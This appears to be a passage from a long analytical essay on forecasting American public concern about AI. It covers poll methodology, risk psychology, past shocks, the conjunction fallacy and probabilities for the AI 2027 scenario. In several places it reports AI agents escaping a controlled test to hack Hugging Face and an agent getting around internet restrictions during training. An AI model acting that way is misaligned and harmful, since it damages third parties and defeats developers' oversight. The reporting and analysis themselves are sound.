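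Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones by reminding people of a topic or making them want to be consistent. In a 1948 experiment, Americans' support for letting communist reporters work in the US rose from a little over a third to almost three-quarters when the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed to work in the Soviet Union. Quinnipiac asked people how much they trusted information from AI before asking about harm, which may have reminded them of AI's mistakes. In its July 2026 poll, Gallup asked about the most important problem before asking about the economy. The reverse order would probably have led more people to name the economy.

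Telephone and online polls can differ even when the wording is identical. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to a live interviewer than to a screen, and online panels may contain too many keen users of technology. In Chapman University's online fear survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. A panel with 20 points too many weekly users and 20 points too few people who never use AI would understate that fear by 1.8 points, which is a small bias but about the size of Pew's change over a year. A pollster would have to ask the same question both by telephone and online at the same time to measure the effect of the method.

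The largest differences come from prompting. Healthcare is a good example because pollsters asked about it in three ways in the autumn of 2026:

| Question | Share choosing healthcare |
|---|---|
| How important is this issue to your vote? | 50% of registered voters said "extremely" |
| Which three issues on this list matter most? | 28% of registered voters included it |
| What is the country's most important problem? | 3% of adults named it |

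The 50% is a Gallup result reported in UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. The 28% comes from an online poll that listed 21 issues, described by Rowland (2026) in *Poll*, and the 3% is from Gallup's open question in September. One kind of answer can't be converted into another at a fixed rate. Climate change got 29% on the first, prompted question, more than half of healthcare's 50%, but only 1% on the open question, a third of healthcare's 3%.

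The April comparison at the start of this section has the same explanation. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had entered Chapman's top ten fears for the first time, with harm to politics in third place and harm to the economy in seventh. But 2026 was also the first year the survey asked specifically about fears of AI, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. These fears could not have made the list before, so their appearance is not evidence that they grew. The third-place fear was also only 0.1 points ahead of fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill, a difference of about one person in a sample of 1,221.

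### Choosing a series to forecast

The best series depends on the claim in the scenario, but a few rules apply to most of them.

- **Measure the quantity the story needs.** AI 2027's poll claim is about salience, so Pew's series can't settle it. If the story has Congress passing a strict AI law, the forecaster should look at both support for regulation and salience.
- **Prefer a question with a history.** The pollster should have asked it several times with the same wording, answers and method. Pew's question on concern meets this standard better than the AP-NORC and extinction questions, for which a single result gives a level but no trend. Forecasts for those need wider ranges.
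- **Don't join results from different pollsters.** Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. In May, Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported a Gallup figure of seven in ten. That looks like a rise of 5 points in two months, but different wording and sampling error could easily account for it.
- **Forecast percentages instead of ranks, and use unrounded figures if the pollster publishes them.** For a topic as rare as AI in Gallup's question, the weighted counts are far more informative than the printed percentages.
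- **Put the threshold well outside the noise.** Suppose Pew repeats its 2026 poll with the same number of people and opinion hasn't changed at all. There is still about a one-in-three chance that it reports 53% or more. The chance that it reports 56% or more is below 1%, so a result that high would be good evidence of a real rise.

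## Forecasting changes in public concern

In most months, poll results change little, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would do well until an event frightened people. A scenario's claims about the public matter most at those times. To forecast how opinion will shift then, the forecaster needs to know what alarms people and how far past shocks have moved opinion.

### What makes a risk frightening

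In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised influential research on how people judge hazards. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly or controllable they seemed. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, captured most of the differences. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

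AI should score high on both dimensions, so the theory predicts that people will fear it more than its record of harm suggests and will want it regulated. The polls fit that prediction, but the theory is less helpful for predicting change. It implies that fear should fall as chatbots become familiar, and people who use AI a lot do worry less. But Marketplace's correspondent couldn't tell from the survey data whether using AI reassures people or technology enthusiasts use it more. Americans also became less optimistic about AI's effect on jobs over a year when more of them considered themselves knowledgeable about it. Another psychologist, Lennart Sjöberg, found that ratings like Slovic's explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals.

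*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some hazards cause an uproar and others don't. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of a hazard, and each can play it up or down. The reaction may have its own effects, such as lost sales or new laws, which then become news. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) tested parts of this explanation on 128 hazard events and found that the number of people exposed to a hazard influenced the public response more than the number killed or injured.

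For AI, this framework predicts that similar warnings can have very different effects depending on who passes them on. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got roughly 1 million in two days. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, his post passed 100 million within days. Fortune calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike made the milder claim that safety was losing out to products, while Coxon warned about human extinction. The framework can explain all three results afterwards, but it doesn't provide a way to predict which post would spread, which is the usual criticism of it.

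In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a dramatic event makes the public notice a problem and demand a solution. People then realise what they would have to give up to solve it, get discouraged or bored, and move on to a newer problem. Agencies and laws created during the alarm often survive it. Downs would expect attention to AI to surge after an incident and fade once people saw the drawbacks of slowing it down. Americans already see one possible drawback, falling behind China, since most respondents to the September CBS News poll thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Downs based the cycle mainly on the environmental movement and didn't say how long each stage lasts, so almost any rise and fall will fit it. Forecasters can get those durations from past shocks.

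### How far past shocks moved the polls

The table shows changes in American opinion after five shocks. The nuclear figures come from a question CBS News repeated for decades, except those for Fukushima, which come from a Gallup question. The last two rows use Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) gives the two later figures for terrorism.

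| Shock | Measure | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Approve of building more nuclear plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986) |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Approve of building more nuclear plants | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) | 57% (2008) |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Favour nuclear energy | 57% (early March 2011) | No reading | 57% (March 2012) |
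| Attacks of September 2001 | Name terrorism as top problem | Under 1% | 46% (October 2001) | Under 1% (August 2026) |
| Covid-19, early 2020 | Name the virus as top problem | Under 1% | 45% (April 2020) | Under 0.5% (September 2026) |

Three Mile Island is the closest comparison to an AI accident without casualties. A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and nobody died at the time. The technology was new and frightening, and experts insisted that it was safe. But the 23-point fall in support for nuclear power overstates the accident's effect because the earlier poll was almost two years old, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened 12 days before the accident. Support didn't recover before the next disaster.

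Chernobyl resembles an AI disaster in a foreign country with a different safety record. American support for nuclear power fell by 12 points between two polls taken seven years apart, so some of the fall may have come before the accident.

Fukushima is the best-timed case, because Gallup had asked its question days before the earthquake. Later that month, CBS News found that approval of new plants had dropped to 43%, from 57% in 2008. A year after the accident, Gallup's figure was the same as before it. In Japan, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun didn't find majority support for restarting the country's reactors until 2023, twelve years after the accident. An American forecaster should therefore expect a foreign AI accident to have a much smaller and shorter effect on public concern than one at home.

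The attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and the US went to war, so they are better used as an upper limit on how an AI incident might change public concern than as a comparison for most incidents. They also show how people can stay worried about a problem after they stop naming it as a top one. Gallup found that the share of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism rose from 24% in April 2000 to 59% in October 2001. It stayed above 24% for many years, even when few Americans still named terrorism as a top problem.

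**Covid-19** is a better model for harm that affects everyone's daily life and keeps coming back, but a bad one for a single security breach that most people only read about. Its salience rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April and stayed in double digits for most of the next two years as new waves arrived.

The Ebola scare of 2014 was smaller than the last two but may be more relevant to AI. Ebola reached the US that autumn, and 5% of Americans named it as the top problem in Gallup's October poll, though only two people died of it in the country. News coverage was intense, but the outbreak soon ended and public attention faded.

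For a scenario with mass unemployment, the financial crisis is the obvious comparison. In Gallup's polls, 31% of Americans named an economic issue as the country's most important problem in December 2007, and 86% did in February 2009. The share didn't fall below 50% until September 2013. People kept naming the economy because they were still living with the damage. The boredom Downs described seems to matter less when a problem keeps hurting a large part of the public.

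In the same record, issues displace one another. Just before the 2001 attacks, 39% of Americans named an economic problem. In October only 20% did, although the country was in a recession, and the share did not return to 40% until February 2002. In April 2020, when unemployment was close to 15%, just 13% named an economic problem, presumably because many saw the virus as the cause. Gallup could also record harm from AI under another heading, since workers who lose their jobs to it may answer "unemployment".

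The best evidence about AI itself comes from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. A new technology that people could try for themselves therefore caused a lasting 14-point rise in concern, while AI's salience never went above about 1%.

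### Combining a calm case with a shock case

These histories suggest treating salience as a mixture of two cases. In the calm case, it stays near its current level. In the shock case, some event raises it several times over. With invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance to the calm case, with salience near 1%, and a 15% chance to the shock case, with salience near 8%. The mean is

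0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 8% = 2.05%

The median is about 1%, because salience ends up there in 85% of cases. The mean is higher because salience can jump by many points but can't fall below zero.

A forecaster who is asked for a median and gives the mean of 2% will be too high 85% of the time. Pooling forecasts doesn't correct this if everyone makes the same mistake, because the median of their answers is still a mean. The mistake is easy to make because the shock is vivid, and adding a little to the calm figure seems a fair way to account for it. But 2% is an unlikely outcome in both cases. It's better to state both cases with their probabilities, or to give a range. In this example, an 80% interval has to stretch from about 1% to about 8%.

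The 15% also depends on how long a shock lasts. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of an event that raises AI's salience to 8% for three months. The chance that a particular month's poll shows the increase is only about 5%, but the chance that the year's highest poll shows it is 20%. Many scenario writers are picturing the highest month, although the question resolves on a specified date.

Large, sudden jumps in public concern have been rare, which is a reason to keep the probability low. Since 2000, there have been two clear cases of a subject going from almost nobody naming it to more than 40% naming it within months: terrorism and Covid-19. That is about one every thirteen years. Smaller jumps are more common. GZERO Media reports that the share naming the government rose by 9 points to 29% after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but the government was already a common answer.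 For AI to go from 1% to 8% in a given year, something would have to affect Americans more than Ebola did. I would put the probability of that below 15% for a typical past year. It may be higher now because AI systems are more capable and more widely used, but we can't estimate how much higher from the historical record.

### Why forecasts of salience were too high

AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 2% for the end of 2025, and the question resolved at 0.625%. The starting value was about 0.4%, so they were predicting roughly a fivefold increase in a year. A forecast of no change would have been at least five times closer.

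The two-case arithmetic also gives 2%, and some respondents may have confused a mean with a median, but there are other explanations. Epoch AI found that some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make public attention spike. It suspects that many others didn't think hard about the exact number and picked a round one like 1% or 2%.

The respondents were also unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome. People who think about AI a lot can easily overestimate how often others do. Even if the respondents are right about the danger, their beliefs could be a poor guide to how the public will answer Gallup's polls.

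If the chance of a shock was 15%, a quiet year was by far the most likely result, so one quiet year doesn't prove that the forecast gave a shock too much probability. The better evidence against the 2% median is that it was far above the starting level. A median should be that high only if a large increase is about as likely as not.

Forecasters on Metaculus have made a bolder prediction about January 2028. Their combined estimate of the share naming AI or computer technology was 19.3% in October 2025 but had fallen to 11.7% by July 2026. Commenters who argued for a lower number pointed out that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% for three years, and that even the biggest issues get modest scores, such as 14% for immigration and 9% for inflation.

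Some of the fall may have come from a change in the group, which shrank from 136 forecasters to 96. If those who left had higher estimates, the total would fall without anyone changing their mind. Still, 11.7% is very high. In September 2026, 11% of Americans named the economy in general and 10% named immigration, so to reach that level AI would have to become one of the country's leading worries within sixteen months.

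Metaculus usually reports a median for questions like this, so the typical forecaster now treats the shock as the main case. The forecast would be easier to defend if it were a mean. With a calm case at 1% and a shock case at 30%, a 37% chance of the shock would produce that mean. That is still a high probability for a rise that has occurred for only a few subjects this century.

### AI 2027's claims about the public

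*AI 2027* makes three dated claims about public opinion. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, a net approval of −35%. In October 2027, after the leak about OpenBrain's misaligned model, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

The protest would be weak evidence about the public as a whole, whether or not it happened. Ten thousand people is about 0.003% of the population, and a well-organised movement can gather that many while everyone else's opinion stays the same. Crowd estimates also vary, so a forecasting question about the protest's size should name the source whose count will decide the answer.

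The approval figure looks more cautious. Max Harms, who reviewed the scenario, expected AI companies to be more popular than this. The *AI 2027* reply to critics put OpenAI's net approval at −24% already in spring 2025 and predicted that it would fall further as people lost jobs. From that starting point, the forecast required a drop of 11 points in just over two years. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, a net figure of −28%. However, the poll asked about AI in general, and people can dislike a technology without disliking any one company.

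The 20% is harder to reach, for reasons the team gave when defending its forecast that only 4% would name AI in Gallup's 2027 polls. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team had underestimated how unhappy people would be about AI that can hack autonomously. The team replied that the scariest abilities would stay secret and that Gallup's number is hard to raise even for problems that worry many people. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and the team doubted that hacker AIs would get more than four times as much concern.

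The 4% and the 20% are compatible if the lower figure describes 2027 before the leak, which would make them the team's own forecasts for a fairly calm case and a shock. But a newspaper story would then have to raise salience by 16 points within a month. Terrorism and Covid-19 raised it by more, but only after deaths and widespread disruption. The public in the scenario has read about a dangerous AI but hasn't yet been harmed by it, which is closer to the Ebola scare. The scenario also includes earlier job losses and foreign propaganda, so the public is already angry when the leak happens. That makes 20% possible, but I would put it near the top of the plausible range even if the leak happens.

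A forecaster can accept that such a leak would raise salience to 20% and still forecast a low number. If a backlash like this has a 10% chance of happening in October 2027, and salience would otherwise be 1.5%, the mean forecast is 3.35% and the median is 1.5%.

### The security incidents of summer 2026

The summer of 2026 was a rough test of how the public reacts to AI behaving dangerously. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

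To estimate the effect, we need polls that asked the same question in the same way shortly before and after. Few polls qualify. The CBS News poll of mid-September gives no earlier figures. Chapman University published its fear survey in October but had interviewed people in the spring. Saad found that more workers feared losing their jobs to technology in September 2026 than a year earlier, but that increase includes the effects of everything else that happened in between.

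Gallup's question about the most important problem is the best available measure of public concern. The July interviews ran from the 1st to the 19th (Gallup, 2026). They overlapped with the attack on Hugging Face but ended a day before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the July result is close to a baseline. The share of respondents naming technology rose from below 0.5% in July to 1% in August and September, a change small enough to be noise.

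The result still limits how large the effect could have been. Gallup rounds to whole percentages, so a reported 1% could mean that as many as fourteen people in each sample of about 1,000 named technology. Even then, the true share would be below roughly 2% after allowing for sampling error. The incidents therefore raised the share naming technology by less than about 2 points, which rules out anything like the 5% that named Ebola.

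Reuters/Ipsos asked about concern more directly. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is 3.8 points, so chance alone could explain the rise. The new high is also weak evidence of growing concern, because if Reuters/Ipsos asked every month and opinion never changed, the seventh reading would still be the highest about one time in seven.

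The August poll came after the Hugging Face attack, so this comparison can only measure the effect of September's news. That month also brought midterm election campaigning and more arguments about data centres. Researchers with Gallup's individual July interviews could do slightly better by comparing people who answered just before and just after the attack became public. Interviewing the same people more than once would be better still.

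I think the incidents probably increased concern by a few points at most and left salience almost unchanged. A forecaster would expect this from a frightening event that did most people no harm, but it is weak evidence about how the public would react to an incident that shuts down hospitals.

### Experiments with alarming stories

Experiments can separate the effect of particular headlines from that of other news because researchers randomly assign what people read. The largest such study on this subject is *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without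 reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more than catastrophe did throughout.

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, ran a simpler study in 2023. She asked Americans and Dutch people to list possible causes of human extinction before and after they saw a news item about the danger of AI, and more of them listed AI afterwards. But people who have just seen news about AI are likely to mention it, and may also guess what the researcher hopes to find.

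Neither study shows that a story will change a national poll months later. The participants had to look at the material, and the researchers measured the effect almost immediately. An experiment during the 2006 election for governor of Texas suggests that such effects can fade quickly. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) randomised where and when a campaign ran its television advertisements. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone within about a week.

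Repetition may matter more than any single story. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) invited residents of New Haven to watch the evening news every day for a week and secretly edited the programmes. People who saw several added stories about weaknesses in American defence rated defence as a more important problem afterwards. That rating is closer to a measure of salience than anything in the AI experiments, and the result suggests that months of continuous coverage could make AI more salient in a way that one leak can't.

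A forecaster can apply an experimental result to a poll by multiplying the effect on each reader by the share of the public who see the story and the fraction of the effect that remains on the polling date. Suppose a story raises concern by 5 points among those who see it, 69% of adults see it, and a fifth of the effect remains at the next poll. Concern would rise by about 0.7 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If the coverage continued and none of the effect faded, the rise would be about 3.5 points.

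## Putting a probability on the whole scenario

A forecaster can't work out the probability of a whole scenario from the separate probabilities of its claims alone. *AI 2027* combines rapid AI progress, soaring revenue, a theft and a public backlash, and the probability that all of them happen depends on how much each one changes the likelihood of the others.

### Why detail persuades

Two events together can never be more likely than either of them alone:

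P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Under the conjunction rule, each detail a writer adds to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. For example, every future in which China steals a model and a whistleblower leaks a memo is also a future in which a whistleblower leaks a memo, so the two events together can't be more likely than the leak alone. Readers tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely, because a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe.

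The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in July 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical answer (the geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% with the invasion, more than three times as high. The gap was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with typical answers of 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% with a dramatic price rise.

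*Conjunction Fallacy* notes that each group saw only one statement, so the result can't come from people misreading the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion". But the analysts who saw the shorter statement may not have thought of Poland. In that case, 0.14% was the worse estimate, and mentioning the invasion helped the other group. If a scenario makes an outcome seem more likely, that can be a good reason to raise the outcome's probability, as long as the full scenario gets a lower probability than the outcome.

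Changing the question removes much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey, and 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. This fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they gave a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, and to 11% with both changes. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins explains the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that counting makes many such biases disappear. A forecaster can ask how many of 100 possible futures contain the whistleblower's leak, and how many of those also contain the poll result.

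### What happens when people list the possibilities

People also give different probabilities to the same event when its description gets longer. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They think people judge descriptions of events by how much evidence each description brings to mind:

judged probability of H rather than A = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose the description "AI development slows down before 2028" has a support of 3 and "it doesn't" has a support of 7. The judged probability of a slowdown is its share of the total support, or 30%. Now suppose someone rewrites the first description as "AI development slows down before 2028 because of a war, a chip shortage, a new law or anything else". If the examples raise its support to 6, the judged probability rises to 6 ÷ 13, or 46%, although the event is the same.

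Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the share of American deaths due to various causes. The students put natural causes at 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, closer to the true share of about 92%. Listing unnatural causes separately raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true share of about 8%. To check that people weren't treating the list as a hint, the researchers asked them to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of their own phone number. Across the digits, the answers still added up to more than 100%.

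Later studies mostly support this. Karmarkar (2022) summarises research in which people thought a patient was more likely to survive after reading a list of ways the patient could survive. But Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. The extra words made the event harder to process, and people took that difficulty as a sign that it was unlikely. A long scenario should therefore inflate probabilities most when its path is new to the reader.

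Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, tested whether working through scenarios improves them. In one exercise, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that their probabilities for this basic question added up to 1.0, as they should. When the experts then judged separate branches that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the total rose to 1.58 on average. It reached 2.09 among "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

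The foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, according to Econlib (2006), and the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Dividing each probability by the total makes them sum to 1 again, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy. After this correction, the foxes were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs.

*AI 2027* similarly describes one future month by month and leaves the rest as "something else". It helps to write down a probability for the main outcome before reading the story. The reader can then describe a few rival futures in similar detail and check that all the probabilities still add up to 100%.

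### Multiplying the steps, and when not to

The probability of a chain of claims is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for longer chains. Suppose a story makes five claims, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five come true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each success makes the next more likely, the factors might be 80%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 95%, and the product is 62%.

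Each claim, taken alone, can have the same probability in both stories. If the first claim is 80% likely, the second could be 90% likely when the first is true and 40% likely when it is false, and still be 80% likely overall. With five claims at 80%, the chance that all come true could be anything from zero, if exactly one claim fails in every possible outcome, to 80%, if they always succeed or fail together. A list of separate forecasts therefore puts few limits on the probability of the whole story.

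People who know about the conjunction rule can easily overcorrect. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method would then have given him 25%, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

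The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists several causes:

- **Too little updating.** A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, but it is hard to imagine in advance how much those wins would change one's mind.
- **Optional stages.** Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth.
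- **Moderate numbers.** The market's 75% implied something like 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention. Few people are comfortable giving such high numbers at every stage.
- **Extra stages.** A sceptic can always divide the path into more steps.

The 25% that the method implied in March is stronger evidence against it than the 2% from August. One surprising nomination doesn't prove that the 2% was wrong, and Arbital allows that a low number may have been reasonable then. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, thinks Yudkowsky's point may also help explain why people fail to multiply when events really are independent. That would make sense if most chains of events people meet in ordinary life are dependent.

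The formula behind the method is always true and only the inputs can be wrong, so Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending never using it. But small errors in the inputs compound. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying six conditional probabilities: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The product is about 5%, but adding ten percentage points to each input, capped at 100%, raises it to about 13%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to over 10%.

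Whether to multiply the probabilities of the stages depends on the question. The full scenario in *AI 2027* requires a superhuman coder, a theft and a leak, so multiplying their conditional probabilities is correct, and adding a requirement should lower the answer. But AI could escape human control by 2030 without a theft or leak, so the same product would be far too low for that outcome. An estimate for that outcome also has to include the other routes to it. This can mislead too, because an alarmed writer can raise the estimate by listing more routes, just as a sceptic can lower it by adding stages. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens.

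### Joining progress, deployment and concern

Faster AI progress should bring more revenue and more incidents, so the three strands of a scenario are unlikely to be independent. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Fast AI progress | Slower AI progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this pace | 30% | 70% | |
| Deployment matches the story | 80% | 30% | 45% |
| Concern matches the story | 30% | 10% | 16% |

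If the story requires fast progress, the correct calculation uses only the column for fast progress, 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.30, which gives 7.2%. This assumes that deployment and concern are linked only through AI progress. Multiplying the overall figures, 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.16, treats the strands as independent and gives 2.2%, less than a third of the correct probability.

Concern can also prevent the rest of the story by slowing development. If half of the backlashes did that before the last steps, the 7.2% would fall to 3.6%. Effects that run in a circle are awkward to calculate by hand, so forecasters simulate them:

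1. Draw a value for each uncertain constant, such as how fast AI improves when nobody slows it down.
2. For each month, improve the AI by that amount and update revenue to match.
3. Draw whether an incident happens, with a higher chance if the AI is more capable. If one does, raise concern and then let it fade.
4. Draw whether a company or government slows development, with a chance that depends on recent incidents and concern. If one does, reduce the speed of progress in the following months.

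The probability of the scenario is the share of 10,000 simulation runs in which all the chosen events happen. The AI Futures Model, the *AI 2027* team's current forecasting model, simulates the feedback between AI and AI research but doesn't simulate public concern.

A simulation that redraws its constants every month, instead of once per run, understates the uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles either every three months or every six, with equal probability. Over two years, it would grow 256-fold (eight doublings) or 16-fold (four). If the simulation chooses between the two rates afresh each month, fast and slow months mostly cancel out, and nearly every run produces about six doublings. The forecaster would then be almost certain of a roughly 64-fold increase, which neither rate would produce.

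Some links have much better evidence than others. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team estimates that the index is now rising 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth each year. It expects slower growth, of five to seven times a year, and says the relationship leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins. The link from incidents to concern has little evidence beyond the summer of 2026, when frightening incidents hardly moved the polls. A simulation should therefore draw the strength of that link from a wide range.

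### Asking for a region around the story

A scenario has almost no chance of coming true in every detail. If it contains twenty independent details, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about one in a million. This is a weak criticism because, as the host of AXRP pointed out when interviewing Lifland, whatever does happen will also contain many unlikely details.

A more useful number is the probability of a region, meaning all the futures close enough to the story for the forecast to count as a success. A forecaster might give the superhuman coder a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. If the months of 2027 are equally likely, March 2027 gets about 1.7%, while 2026–2028 as a whole gets 40%. The 40% figure is much more helpful for deciding whether to prepare for a world like *AI 2027*.

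To define the region, the forecaster decides which parts of the story matter and how far off each can be. For *AI 2027*, the region might include every future in which a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2028, AI takes over most AI research within two years after that, and officials help decide whether to continue. It could leave open the name of the leading company and the thief's nationality. Settling this before the events prevents a supporter from widening the region until it includes whatever happened.

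The other futures need regions too, such as the same path at half the speed, a deliberate slowdown, or a technical plateau. If every possible future falls into exactly one region, the probabilities must add up to 100%, which exposes the error Tetlock found. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the future this way when it gave its experts slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

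In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had implied that the forecast dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but the team hadn't thought much about this, and some members had assumed they didn't. Under the new assumption, team member Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that there would be an automated coder by January 2030.

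The leading companies were slowing down at about the same time. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October.

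These decisions followed incidents inside the companies, while public concern barely changed. A simulation in which only voters and politicians can slow AI down would have missed them.

On a strict reading, the AI Futures condition failed as soon as OpenAI paused. That would make the forecast useless, because companies will probably pause again for a week or two. A short pause at one company also needn't delay the best available AI. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A workable rule might be that the condition fails if safety concerns or a government order stop the company with the most capable model from training its successors for more than three months in total.

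To turn Halstead's 60% into an unconditional forecast, we also need to estimate how likely such a slowdown is and what effect it would have. This table describes 100 possible futures, using invented figures for everything except the 60.

| If nobody slowed AI down | Futures | Someone slows it down | Nobody does | Automated coder by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coder would arrive by January 2030 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
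| It would arrive later or never | 40 | 4 | 36 | 0 |

A slowdown is more likely in the first row because fast progress causes more incidents. Half of the 24 futures with a slowdown still get the coder in time, which gives 36 + 12 = 48 futures and an unconditional forecast of 48%. This is the number to give when asked whether an automated coder will exist by January 2030, and someone who answers 60% will be overconfident even if the technical forecast is perfect.

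Voiding the conditional forecast if a slowdown happens and scoring it otherwise would make Halstead's 60% look too high on average. This method excludes more of the fast futures than the slow ones, so only 36 of the 72 futures without a slowdown (50%) contain the coder. The probability of the coder "if nobody were to slow AI down" can differ from its probability "in the futures where nobody does", so a forecaster should specify which one the number refers to.

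The two endings of *AI 2027* are also conditional. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to show what success could look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They tried for some time to write a slowdown that didn't rely on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't find realistic geopolitics for it. He agreed that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should. That ending therefore shows one way a slowdown could succeed, but not that slowdowns would usually turn out this way.

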